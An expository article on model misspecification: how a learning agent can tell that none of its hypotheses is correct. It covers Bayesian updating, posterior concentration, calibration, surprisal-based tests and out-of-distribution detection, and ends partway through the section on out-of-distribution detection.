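# How a learning agent can detect that all its hypotheses are wrong

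## What does it mean for every hypothesis an agent considers to be wrong?

A learning agent is anything that revises its expectations as observations come in, such as a scientist, a statistical program or a robot. It typically starts with a list of candidate explanations, its hypothesis set, and uses the observations to work out which one deserves the most trust. Much of learning theory assumes that one of the candidates is right, but often none of them is. In 1998 two teams of astronomers tried to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing, and found that it was speeding up. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, point out that the teams' model of the cosmos had no cosmological constant, the term that physicists now use for dark energy. Better estimates within that model would not have made up for the missing term.

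For example, suppose an agent watches someone flip a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses: that the coin lands heads 30% of the time, or that it lands heads 80% of the time. Both hypotheses are wrong, and the agent can discover this only from the flips.

### When hypotheses make exact predictions

An agent can easily detect that all its hypotheses are wrong if each one predicts every outcome with certainty. Suppose the agent holds three exact rules instead: every flip lands heads, the flips alternate starting with heads, or the flips repeat a pattern of two heads and two tails. The coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. The first flip fits all three rules. The second eliminates alternation, the third eliminates "always heads", and the fourth eliminates the pairs. No rule is left, so the agent can tell that all three were wrong.

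In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) built a learning method on this kind of elimination and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. The version space is the set of all hypotheses that agree with every example so far. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a program that guesses which articles a person reads. Each hypothesis is a combination of features, such as "about crime and not local". After five articles, two candidates remain: the person reads everything about crime, or only the crime articles that are not local. If the person then reads an article about music with no crime in it, both candidates are ruled out. The version space is now empty, which means that none of the hypotheses the program started with described the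 person's taste.

Even when the examples rule out every hypothesis in the set, the cause is ambiguous, because one mislabelled example can also empty the set. The agent can't avoid the problem by including every possible rule. With four yes-or-no features, there are 16 kinds of article and 65,536 ways to sort them into "read" and "not read". A set of all 65,536 rules is sure to contain the right one, but for any kind of article the agent has not yet seen, half of the surviving rules predict "read" and half predict "not read". To generalize, an agent has to leave some hypotheses out or favour some over others.

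### When hypotheses give probabilities

Most hypotheses about the world forbid very little. "30% heads" permits any sequence of flips whatever, and gives each one a probability. So an agent that reasons with such hypotheses weighs them instead of striking them out. It begins with a prior, its probabilities for the hypotheses before seeing data; say one half each. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that the agent then observed. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

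P(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(data | h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the set. The result is the posterior.

If ten flips produce five heads, the 30% hypothesis gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁵, about 0.00041, and the 80% hypothesis gives it 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, about 0.00010. The posterior is therefore about 80% for "30% heads" and 20% for "80% heads". A fair coin gives the same sequence a probability of 0.00098, more than twice the higher of those two probabilities, but the agent does not have that hypothesis, so its posterior calculation leaves it out.

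If each of the three rules allows a 10% chance that any flip will depart from it, the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads no longer eliminates all three and sets off the alarm, as it did when the rules were exact. "Always heads" and the rule of pairs each have one miss and a likelihood of 0.9³ × 0.1, or 0.0729. Alternation has three misses and a likelihood of 0.0009. Starting from equal priors, the posterior is 49.7% for "always heads", 49.7% for pairs and 0.6% for alternation. Every likelihood is now a product of 0.9s and 0.1s, so none can reach zero after any finite number of flips, and rescaling makes the posterior add up to 100% however badly all three rules do.

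### How far wrong a hypothesis is

Since an agent can no longer rely on contradiction to show that a hypothesis is wrong, it needs to measure how badly the hypothesis predicts. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the machine-learning name, log loss. An event with probability one half has 1 bit of surprisal, and an event with probability one quarter has 2. Surprisals add over a series of coin flips because likelihoods multiply.

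The entropy of a process is the average surprisal per observation for someone who knows its true probabilities. It measures unavoidable unpredictability: 1 bit a flip for a fair coin, 0.88 for a coin that really does land heads 30% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra that a wrong hypothesis costs on top of this. For a true process P* and a hypothesis P,

KL(P* ‖ P) = Σ P*(x) × log₂ [P*(x) / P(x)]

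where x runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero only if P gives the same probabilities as P*. For the coin, all in bits:

| | Surprisal of heads | Surprisal of tails | Entropy of a coin like this | Average surprisal on the fair coin | KL divergence from the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% heads | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 80% heads | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

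The hypothesis "30% heads" has the smaller divergence from the fair coin, so it is the nearest hypothesis, and the agent's posterior concentrates on it as the flips accumulate. Its average log loss on the fair coin is 1.13 bits per flip, compared with the 0.88 bits expected if the hypothesis were true.

### The formal definition

P* denotes the data-generating process, which is whatever produces the observations, and P_θ denotes the hypotheses, with θ ranging over a set Θ. The hypothesis set is misspecified when no value of θ gives the true process, or P* ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}. In the coin example, Θ contains only 0.3 and 0.8, and the true value is 0.5. If P* is in the set, the set is well specified, or realizable.

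Writers differ on what it takes for P_θ to match P*. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, requires only that some hypothesis give the data their true probabilities. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also require it to identify the right causes. For example, an agent might correctly believe that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, but attribute this to a bend in the metal when the cause is a magnet under the table. This is misspecification under the stricter definition, but no test on the flips alone could detect it, as Cruz-Martinez and colleagues acknowledge. Tests can therefore only address misspecification in Jewson's sense.

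Statisticians also have names for the ways a modeller's list of models can relate to the truth. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, describes three that José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced in 1994. In an M-closed problem, the true process is one of the models on the list, though nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, it is not on the list, and the modeller has a fuller model in mind but uses the list because it is easier to compute or explain. In an M-open problem, the true process is not on the list and the modeller cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or ideas. An inspector who believes the coin is fair, but whose form has boxes only for 30% and 80%, faces an M-complete problem. The agent in the example has no third option in mind, so its problem is M-open.

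The meaning of "M-open" is not quite settled. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reserves the term for cases with no assumed data-generating process. Its example is Shakespeare's complete works, treated as a sequence of letters, because no analysis of them would let anyone generate a 155th sonnet. The coin would not qualify under this definition, since a fair coin is a definite process. Bernardo and Smith's broader definition is more useful for an agent that has to detect whether its list of hypotheses is missing something.

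### Which part is wrong

A hypothesis that yields probabilities for data usually has several parts, and any of them can be wrong. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues sort the errors by where they enter. Structural errors are in the account of the process. For instance, both of the agent's hypotheses treat flips as independent, and if the thrower's habits make each flip tend to repeat the last, changing the predicted percentage of heads won't fix the error. Numerical errors come from approximation, as when a simulation of a tumbling coin uses time steps that are too coarse. Distributional errors are in the assumed form of the randomness, as when a hypothesis assumes bell-shaped noise but very large errors are fairly common. Observational errors are in the measurement, as when a camera records some tails as heads or a person reports only some of the flips. In 2011 the OPERA experiment recorded neutrinos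 that seemed to travel faster than light, but physicists later traced the result to faulty equipment in the timing system rather than an error in the accepted physics.

The prior can also be wrong, but this is a milder problem. Suppose the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the agent starts out 99% sure that the rate is 80%. Each flip shifts the odds towards "30% heads" by 0.84 bits on average, so about eight flips bring the agent to even odds. Jewson notes that the influence of the prior generally shrinks as data accumulate, while more data generally do not correct an error in the model. The exception is a prior of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise, and leaving a hypothesis out of the set has the same effect.

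### Why the truth is usually outside the set

The natural way to fix the coin agent is to have it consider every bias from 0 to 100%, all equally likely at the start, so that the fair coin is included. After n flips with h heads, the agent then gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads, which is Laplace's rule of succession. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay on learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses, describes two sequences that this agent fails to learn. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the agent settles on 50%, which matches the frequency of heads but misses the pattern. If the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent's estimate never settles. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to stop appearing. These patterns could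 be added to the agent's hypotheses, but someone could then think of another pattern that they don't include.

Yao says that in most practical modelling it is nearly impossible to draw up a list of hypotheses that includes the true process. The few exceptions are situations such as computer simulations, where someone wrote the process down. There are also arguments that the difficulty is theoretical as well as practical.

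One reason all of an agent's hypotheses can be wrong is that the agent is too small to model its world exactly. An agent in the physical world is part of what it is trying to model, so a complete model of the world would have to contain a complete model of the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that such an agent cannot hold an exact model of its environment, "at least not in any straightforward way". That qualification is needed because a program can contain its own source code, and a regular world may have a description much shorter than itself. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the big world hypothesis is a more empirical claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes it from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who expect this to remain true because the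 computing power that allows larger agents also makes the world more complex. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) builds the claim into its mathematics by having the environment simulate the agent, which guarantees that the environment has the greater capacity.

Sterkenburg extends a 1963 argument of Hilary Putnam's to prove that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it fails to learn by running it on the sequence so far and always choosing a next outcome to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The original two-hypothesis agent starts by giving heads 55%, so the coin lands tails. Its probability of heads drops to 41%, so the coin lands heads. The probability rises to 52%, so the coin lands tails again. If the sequence continues this way forever, the agent's loss is at least 1 bit on every flip, though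 a short program that includes a copy of the agent would predict the sequence perfectly. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that the shortest program for such a sequence need not be more than a fixed amount longer than the predictor's.

In theory, an agent could avoid having only wrong hypotheses by mixing all computable ones, roughly as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. But the mixture is not computable, so no real agent can run it.

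The diagonal argument (named for its resemblance to Cantor's) shows that every agent has a blind spot, but not whether the actual world falls into it. How an ordinary coin lands doesn't depend on what an observer predicts. But a rival who can anticipate the agent's predictions might well act on them, and then the case is no longer contrived.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda the essay on Bayesianism draws on, makes the criticism more strongly: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." She means that an agent can only use hypotheses it can compute, so it gives probability one to the world being that simple. A commenter on the essay doubts that this always matters, because a learner may be able to identify a process without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns the size of either its largest group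 of mutually connected points or its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But one query is enough to identify the function. If every point in the network connects to every other, the first function returns the number of points and the second returns 1. Someone replying on the same page accepts the example but calls such cases rare outside contrived settings. They add that it is extremely implausible for a set of hypotheses to be broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe, yet feasible both to specify and to learn. That seems right, and this claim about feasibility matters more for real agents than the diagonal argument does.

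A Bayesian agent keeps one guarantee even when its set of hypotheses leaves out the truth. Sterkenburg shows that the agent's total surprisal never exceeds that of any hypothesis in the set by more than minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior. With two hypotheses at one half each, this limit is 1 bit over any number of flips, so the coin agent will predict almost as well as "30% heads". The guarantee is only relative to the hypotheses in the set, and it would still hold if both were much further from the truth.

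## Why does Bayesian updating fail to reveal the error?

Bayes' rule can only move probability from one member of the hypothesis set to another. Dividing the posterior of one hypothesis by the posterior of another makes this visible, because the sum in the denominator of the rule is the same for both and cancels:

P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(data | h₁) / P(data | h₂)]

The data enter only through the ratio of the two likelihoods, so the posterior is the same whether both are large or tiny.

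Suppose the fair coin lands heads 50 times in 100 flips, and the agent began with equal priors. A head followed by a tail has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under "30% heads" and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under "80% heads". With fifty of each, the odds in favour of "30% heads" are (0.21/0.16)⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1, so the agent is 99.9999% sure of a false hypothesis. The same flips favour the missing fair-coin hypothesis over "30% heads" by (0.25/0.21)⁵⁰, or about 6,100 to 1.

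Suppose that a second agent, with the same two hypotheses, watches a coin that really lands heads 30% of the time, and sees 8 heads in 25 flips. Its odds in favor of "30% heads" are (0.3/0.8)⁸ × (0.7/0.2)¹⁷, about 690,000 to 1, so it is also 99.9999% sure. The two agents' posteriors are practically identical, even though the second agent is right and the first is wrong.

### Where the posterior ends up

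More flips don't help the first agent. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that when the true process lies outside the set of hypotheses, under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a limited group of the hypotheses nearest to that process, which he named the asymptotic carrier. The posterior concentrates on the nearest hypothesis if there is only one, but it may never settle if several tie.

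The proof is short when the set is finite and the observations are independent. Let h* be the nearest hypothesis and h any other. Since likelihoods multiply, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of those terms approaches its expected value under the true process P*:

(1/n) × log₂ [P(data | h*) / P(data | h)] → KL(P* ‖ h) − KL(P* ‖ h*)

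The right-hand side is positive because h* is nearer. The log odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of observations, so the odds grow exponentially and eventually outweigh any fixed prior odds, provided neither prior is zero. For the coin, the difference is 0.196 bits per flip, or 19.6 bits over 100 flips, and 2^19.6 is about 800,000, the same figure as before.

The subtraction also removes the distance between the whole set of hypotheses and the truth. An agent whose two hypotheses miss the truth by 5.0 and 5.2 bits per observation gains confidence as fast as one whose hypotheses miss by 0 and 0.2 bits.

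Infinite sets of hypotheses need more care, because the law of large numbers can hold for each hypothesis separately while some hypothesis in the set still happens to fit the sample too well. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended the result to sets that no finite list of parameters can describe. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which putting some prior probability near the nearest hypothesis isn't enough to make the posterior concentrate there. Even when concentration fails, the failure doesn't alert the agent that all its hypotheses are wrong.

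### Why the width of the posterior misleads

An agent can become confident even when all its hypotheses are wrong. When a hypothesis set has a continuous parameter, such as an unknown average, the agent usually reports its uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that holds 95% of its posterior probability. If the set is well specified and smooth enough, then with plenty of data this range also captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) showed that a misspecified posterior still approaches a bell curve that closes in on the nearest hypothesis, but that the curve may have the wrong width. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proved a version without the usual smoothness assumptions, for models whose log-likelihood is concave.

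One example is an agent that estimates an average from n measurements and assumes that the noise has variance 1. Its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, no matter how scattered the measurements are. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the estimate varies three times as much as the agent assumes, and the interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the interval contains it 99.99% of the time.

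The general formula uses two quantities, both evaluated at the nearest hypothesis. V measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak, and J measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. The posterior variance is 1/(nV), while the actual variance of the estimate is J/(nV²). In a well-specified set, J equals V, so the two variances are equal. In the example, V is 1 because of the noise level the agent assumed, while the actual noise makes J equal to 9.

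The same problem can occur with the coin. Suppose an agent considers every bias from 0 to 100% but treats the flips as independent, when in fact the coin repeats its last result 90% of the time. Heads still make up half of the flips in the long run, so the agent settles on 50%. After 1,000 flips, its 95% interval extends about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate, but the share of heads varies by about 9 points either way from one run of 1,000 flips to another. Even an interval of the right width would measure only uncertainty about which hypothesis in the set is closest to the truth, and would not cover the possibility that flips depend on each other.

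Jewson reviews a common fix, which raises every likelihood to a power below one so that the agent learns more slowly. With a power of one half, the odds of 800,000 to 1 shrink to about 900 to 1. Those odds are more sensible, but the agent is still choosing only between 30% and 80%.

### Bayes factors and model averaging

Statisticians often compare whole models, each with its own range of parameter values. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data, averaged over each model's parameters. Suppose one model contains the agent's two hypotheses with equal weight, and the other treats every bias from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the Bayes factor is about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the wider model.

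That reveals the error in the original pair, but only because someone supplied the wider model. If the heads and tails had strictly alternated, the Bayes factor would still have been 1,500 to 1 and would not have revealed the pattern, because neither model's likelihood depends on order.

Model averaging weights each model's prediction by its posterior probability. The coin agent already does this with its two hypotheses, and weights of 60% and 40% could forecast a fair coin perfectly (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%). But updating shifts the weight towards the single nearest hypothesis, and after 100 flips the forecast is 30%. Pooling several models only produces a larger hypothesis set, and the same theorem applies to it.

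### Why the agent expects to be right

An agent might still catch the error by checking its past forecasts for systematic mistakes. The difficulty is that a coherent agent is certain in advance that it will be calibrated, as *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves. An agent is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, which means that no set of bets it considers fair can guarantee it a loss. It is calibrated if, for instance, rain falls on about 30% of the days to which it gives a 30% chance of rain.

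In his setting, the agent gives a probability of rain for each day after seeing everything up to the day before. Someone selects a subset of days by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome. The agent assigns probability one to the claim that, if the subset goes on forever, the difference between the proportion of rainy days in it and the average forecast for those days shrinks to zero.

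A forecast of 30% is the agent's expected value for an outcome that counts 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Given the past, the agent therefore expects each forecast error to be zero on average. Dawid adds up the errors after dividing the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. No error has a variance above 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the variance of the running total never exceeds π²/24. The agent therefore assigns probability one to the total converging, which can happen only if the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

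This claim is strong because the days can be chosen freely. Suppose an agent forecasts a 50% chance of heads on every flip of a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Its forecasts look calibrated over all flips, but the coin never lands heads on the flips that follow a head. Before the first flip, the agent assigned probability zero to being miscalibrated on those flips too.

The two-hypothesis agent is likewise certain, before the first flip, that the long-run share of heads will be either 30% or 80%, and that its forecasts will settle on the correct one. Heads then come up half the time while the agent forecasts 30% forever, an outcome to which it had given probability zero. The agent cannot coherently switch to forecasting 50% after noticing that heads follow half of its 30% forecasts. Dawid points out that a sequential forecaster has already seen its own record when it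 makes each forecast. The agent's 30% forecast already takes all those flips into account, so the record contains no new information for Bayes' rule to use.

This made Dawid doubt that coherence is a complete theory of rationality. He thought a forecaster should treat its own probabilities as a doctor would treat a diagnostic program, relying on them while they seem to work and changing them when they clearly don't. He conceded that such a change is "intrinsically incoherent" and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

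In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but disputed the lesson drawn from it. He argued that no finite run of outcomes contradicts a claim about an infinite limit, and that a forecaster who had really decided in advance how to respond to every possible history would have no reason to change anything later. He also thought that no human could make all those decisions. The coin agent does have a response to every history, but a formula generates those responses from two hypotheses, and nobody considered what 50% heads would mean. Kadane's defence fits an agent that has considered every possibility, and such an agent wouldn't have a misspecified set of hypotheses.

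Dawid had left open whether some coherent agent might be calibrated on every possible sequence. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none can be, because for any such agent there is a process in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by randomizing. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a randomized method that is almost sure to be calibrated on any sequence, with no knowledge of meteorology. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the process, although a bad record is still evidence that the forecaster does not.

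### The charge of immodesty

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) developed Dawid's worry into an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of heads and tails, and after each flip gives a probability that the whole sequence is periodic (repeats one fixed block forever). Any finite run of flips could be the start of a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Suppose also that the agent is open-minded, meaning that whatever it has seen so far, some further flips would raise this probability to at least one half and others would lower it below one half.

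An adversary can then show the agent flips that raise the probability to one half, then flips that lower it again, and repeat this forever, so the agent never settles on an answer. Belot proves that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns adding blocks of flips, a player can keep the agent wavering forever whatever the other player does. Yet the agent's own prior assigns probability zero to the set of all such sequences.

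Belot objects that a Bayesian must be certain of succeeding. A sensible person could choose a method as the best available and still think it might fail, but a Bayesian can't coherently do both. Belot doesn't blame the agent for the failure itself, because every open-minded method fails on this problem. He rejects the defence that the troublesome sequences are mere sceptical fantasies. The flips eventually rule out every false sequence, so these are ordinary hypotheses that an agent might have to face.

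Several replies question the mathematics behind the agent's certainty that it will converge. *Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015) notes that the argument doesn't apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Without that rule, an agent may doubt that it will converge. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson, 2015) accepts the objection to agents with exact probabilities but says that it doesn't extend straightforwardly to agents with imprecise ones. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (Huttegger, 2015) argues that the concern largely disappears when an agent learns from a large but finite number of observations.

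Others dispute Belot's standard of modesty. Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, say that his topological conditions themselves demand extreme opinions, for example about long-run frequencies. They would instead ask whether rival investigators respond to new evidence in a way that can resolve their disputes. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never endorsed such strong conditions, then extend Elga's approach to answer what they consider the best version of his argument. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, identifies several classes of problem in which convergence to the truth is the typical outcome.

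These replies may well rescue Bayesianism from Belot's charge, but they do little to help the coin agent. Before the first flip, the agent assigns a probability below 10⁻²¹ to heads making up between 45% and 55% of 1,000 flips, a result that a fair coin produces 99.8% of the time. The calculation involves finitely many flips, so it needs neither countable additivity nor an infinite limit. The probability is below 10⁻²¹ however the agent divides its prior between the two hypotheses, so replacing the single prior with a set of priors doesn't help either. And two agents who start out 99% sure of opposite hypotheses will come to agree on 30%, which is wrong.

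The coin agent could still detect that something is wrong. Its 100 flips have a total surprisal of 113 bits under "30% heads", but updating compares this only with the 132 bits under "80% heads". To detect the error, the agent has to compare the 113 bits with the 88 bits expected if "30% heads" were true, or with the surprisal under a hypothesis outside the set.

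## How does a wrong hypothesis set differ from an unusual observation?

If a fair coin lands heads 50 times in 100 flips, the hypothesis "30% heads" gives the exact sequence a probability of about 10⁻³⁴. That low probability alone doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the true hypothesis, "50% heads", gives every sequence of 100 flips a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Any 100 flips of a fair coin will therefore produce a sequence that was very improbable in advance.

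### Rarity and surprise

The mathematician Warren Weaver made this point in 1948 with bridge hands. There are more than 635 billion possible hands of thirteen cards, all equally likely, so every hand is extremely rare and none is surprising. As Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, explain, Weaver concluded that an event is surprising when its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the alternatives. His surprise index for an outcome x is

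S(x) = Σ p(y)² / p(x)

where y runs over all possible outcomes. The numerator is the probability that the observed outcome will have on average. If there are N equally likely outcomes, the numerator and the denominator are both 1/N, so the index is always 1. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, contrasts this with the number of legs on a randomly chosen person. The index is close to 1 for two legs and large for any other number.

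Under "30% heads", the numerator for one flip is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so the index is 1.9 for heads and 0.8 for tails. The indices of independent flips multiply, so the index for 50 heads in 100 flips is about 17 billion. But even for 30 heads, the number the hypothesis predicts, it is about 750. This is because the numerator is an average, and sequences with very few heads raise it. They rarely occur as a group, but each one is much more probable than a sequence with 30 heads.

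The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version in 1956 that averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead. It equals the surprisal of the outcome minus the entropy of the hypothesis, which is the surprisal expected if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, this difference is zero for 30 heads in 100 flips and 24.4 bits for 50 heads.

### Comparing surprisal with its expected value

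*Strictly confused*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, calls a hypothesis strictly confused by the data if it predicts them much worse than it would be expected to if it were true. Its example is a coin that supposedly lands heads 90% of the time but gives about 50 heads in 100 flips. If the hypothesis were true, the expected surprisal would be around 47 bits, but the actual surprisal is 174 bits. An observer can tell from this that something is wrong without having thought of a fair coin.

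To judge whether a difference is large, the agent needs to know how much surprisal varies by chance. Under "30% heads", a flip has a surprisal of 1.74 bits with probability 0.3 and 0.51 bits with probability 0.7. The average is the entropy, H = 0.881 bits. The two values are 1.22 bits apart, so the standard deviation is σ = 1.22 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.56 bits. Over n independent flips, the averages add up to nH. The variances also add, so the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. The agent can then compute

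z = (total surprisal − nH) / (σ√n)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds its expected value. The coin agent can do this for each of its hypotheses, and so can the agent from the earlier comparison whose coin really does land heads 30% of the time:

| Flips observed | Hypothesis | Expected bits | Standard deviation | Observed bits | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heads in 100 | 30% heads | 88.1 | 5.6 | 112.6 | 4.4 |
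| 50 heads in 100 | 80% heads | 72.2 | 8.0 | 132.2 | 7.5 |
| 8 heads in 25 | 30% heads | 22.0 | 2.8 | 22.6 | 0.2 |

Both agents are 99.9999% sure of "30% heads", but this test distinguishes them. No single flip gave the first agent reason for alarm, because even heads, the most surprising result it saw, has a 30% chance under its favoured hypothesis.

Arbital presents strict confusion as an alternative to classical significance tests, which depend on someone choosing a feature of the data to examine. People can always find a rare feature after the fact. For example, only one in 16 series of fair flips begins with a four-flip palindrome followed by a five-flip palindrome. A commenter on the page replies that surprisal is also a chosen feature, and that comparing it with its expected value goes beyond Bayes' rule because it uses the probabilities of data that did not occur. The commenter is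 right. The expected 88.1 bits is an average over sequences the agent never saw, which is why the comparison can reveal an error that updating misses. The choice of feature matters too, because every sequence of 100 flips has exactly 100 bits of surprisal under the fair-coin hypothesis, so the comparison would not flag even 100 heads in a row.

An agent can also express the result as a probability. Good suggested adding up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more probable than the observed one. Under "30% heads", these are the sequences with 50 or more heads, whose total probability is about 1 in 45,000.

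Good's total can mislead when many outcomes have nearly equal probabilities. Suppose a wheel has 1,000 numbers, and one comes up 0.0999% of the time while the rest come up slightly more often. If that number comes up, Good's total is below 0.001, though the result is hardly stranger than any other. *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis* (Howard, 2009) instead proposes the s-value, which adds up how much more probable each of the other outcomes was than the one that happened. Values near 1 are surprising, and the s-value is 0.001 for the wheel and 0.9999 for the 50 heads.

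### One strange observation among ordinary ones

An agent with a correct hypothesis can still see something very unusual. Suppose a camera records a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and the agent's hypotheses correctly allow for the camera to fail on one flip in 1,000. In 100 flips, the agent sees 30 heads, 69 tails and one camera failure. The failure has a surprisal of 10 bits, nearly six times that of any flip in the fair-coin run. But the total surprisal is 97.7 bits, and the agent expects 89.2 with a standard deviation of 6.3, so z is only 1.4.

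The two cases also differ in how they change with more data. If a coin is fair and the hypothesis is "30% heads", each flip adds an average of 0.24 bits of excess surprisal. The total excess grows in proportion to the number of flips, n, but the standard deviation grows only with √n. The z-score therefore rises with √n, from about 1.4 after 10 flips to 4.4 after 100 and 44 after 10,000. The single camera failure adds about 9 bits however long the run lasts, which is 1.4 standard deviations in a run of 100 flips and 0.14 in a run of 10,000.

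An agent can detect a large error faster than a small one. Suppose its hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 30% of the time. If the coin is fair, the results reach a z-score of 3 against that hypothesis after about 47 flips on average. If the coin lands heads 35% of the time, this takes about 750 flips.

Outliers can be evidence of misspecification if they occur too often. The agent expects one camera failure in 1,000 flips. Two or more failures would happen by chance in about a quarter of runs of 1,000 flips, but ten or more would happen in only about one run in nine million. Any one of the ten failures would be an acceptable outlier on its own, but together they show that the hypotheses' failure rate is wrong.

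Cruz-Martinez and colleagues draw the same distinction for physics. A rare event supports a model if it happens as often as the model predicts. Detectors seldom pick up gravitational waves from merging black holes, but they do so at rates consistent with theory. A model is misspecified if events happen at the wrong rate, have unexpected properties, or appear where they would be impossible under the model.

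Particle physicists have learned to be careful about early signs of a wrong rate. In 2003 the LEPS experiment reported a new kind of particle, the pentaquark, at 4.6 standard deviations, and in 2015 the Large Hadron Collider showed an excess of photon pairs at 3.9 standard deviations. Both signals disappeared with more data. By convention, physicists now wait for five standard deviations before claiming a discovery. The coin agent's 4.4 standard deviations would fall short, but about 130 flips would be enough on average to reach five.

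A growing z-score doesn't show which part of the hypotheses is wrong. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced that it had found gravitational waves from the early universe, but researchers later attributed the signal to dust in our galaxy. Similarly, if the agent's hypotheses had said that the camera never fails, one failure would have ruled them all out, even if their predictions about heads and tails were correct.

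### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Machine learning researchers have mostly studied a different problem, called out-of-distribution detection. A detector examines one input, such as a photograph, and decides whether it comes from a different source than the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the task for a classifier trained on examples from a fixed list of classes. After training, the classifier receives some inputs from those classes and some from other classes. It should label the first group correctly and flag the second, without any advance information about what the second group looks like or how common it is.

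This also differs from looking for outliers. An albino cat is an outlier in a collection of pet photographs, but it still comes from the same source as the rest, while a photograph of an airplane probably doesn't.

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score crosses a threshold. Some measure how far the classifier's internal features for the input are from its features for the training examples. Others use the classifier's confidence in its preferred label. A third approach is to train a generative model, which learns a probability density over whole inputs, and to flag any input with a low density. (A density is probability per unit of volume, and it takes the place of probability for continuous measurements.)

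The density approach, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, seems the closest to measuring surprisal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that it can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The average surprisal was 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers were less surprising by about 3,300 bits per image, and a detector that flagged low densities would have missed them.

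The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to the frogs and trucks. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is especially common when the foreign images are simpler than the training images.

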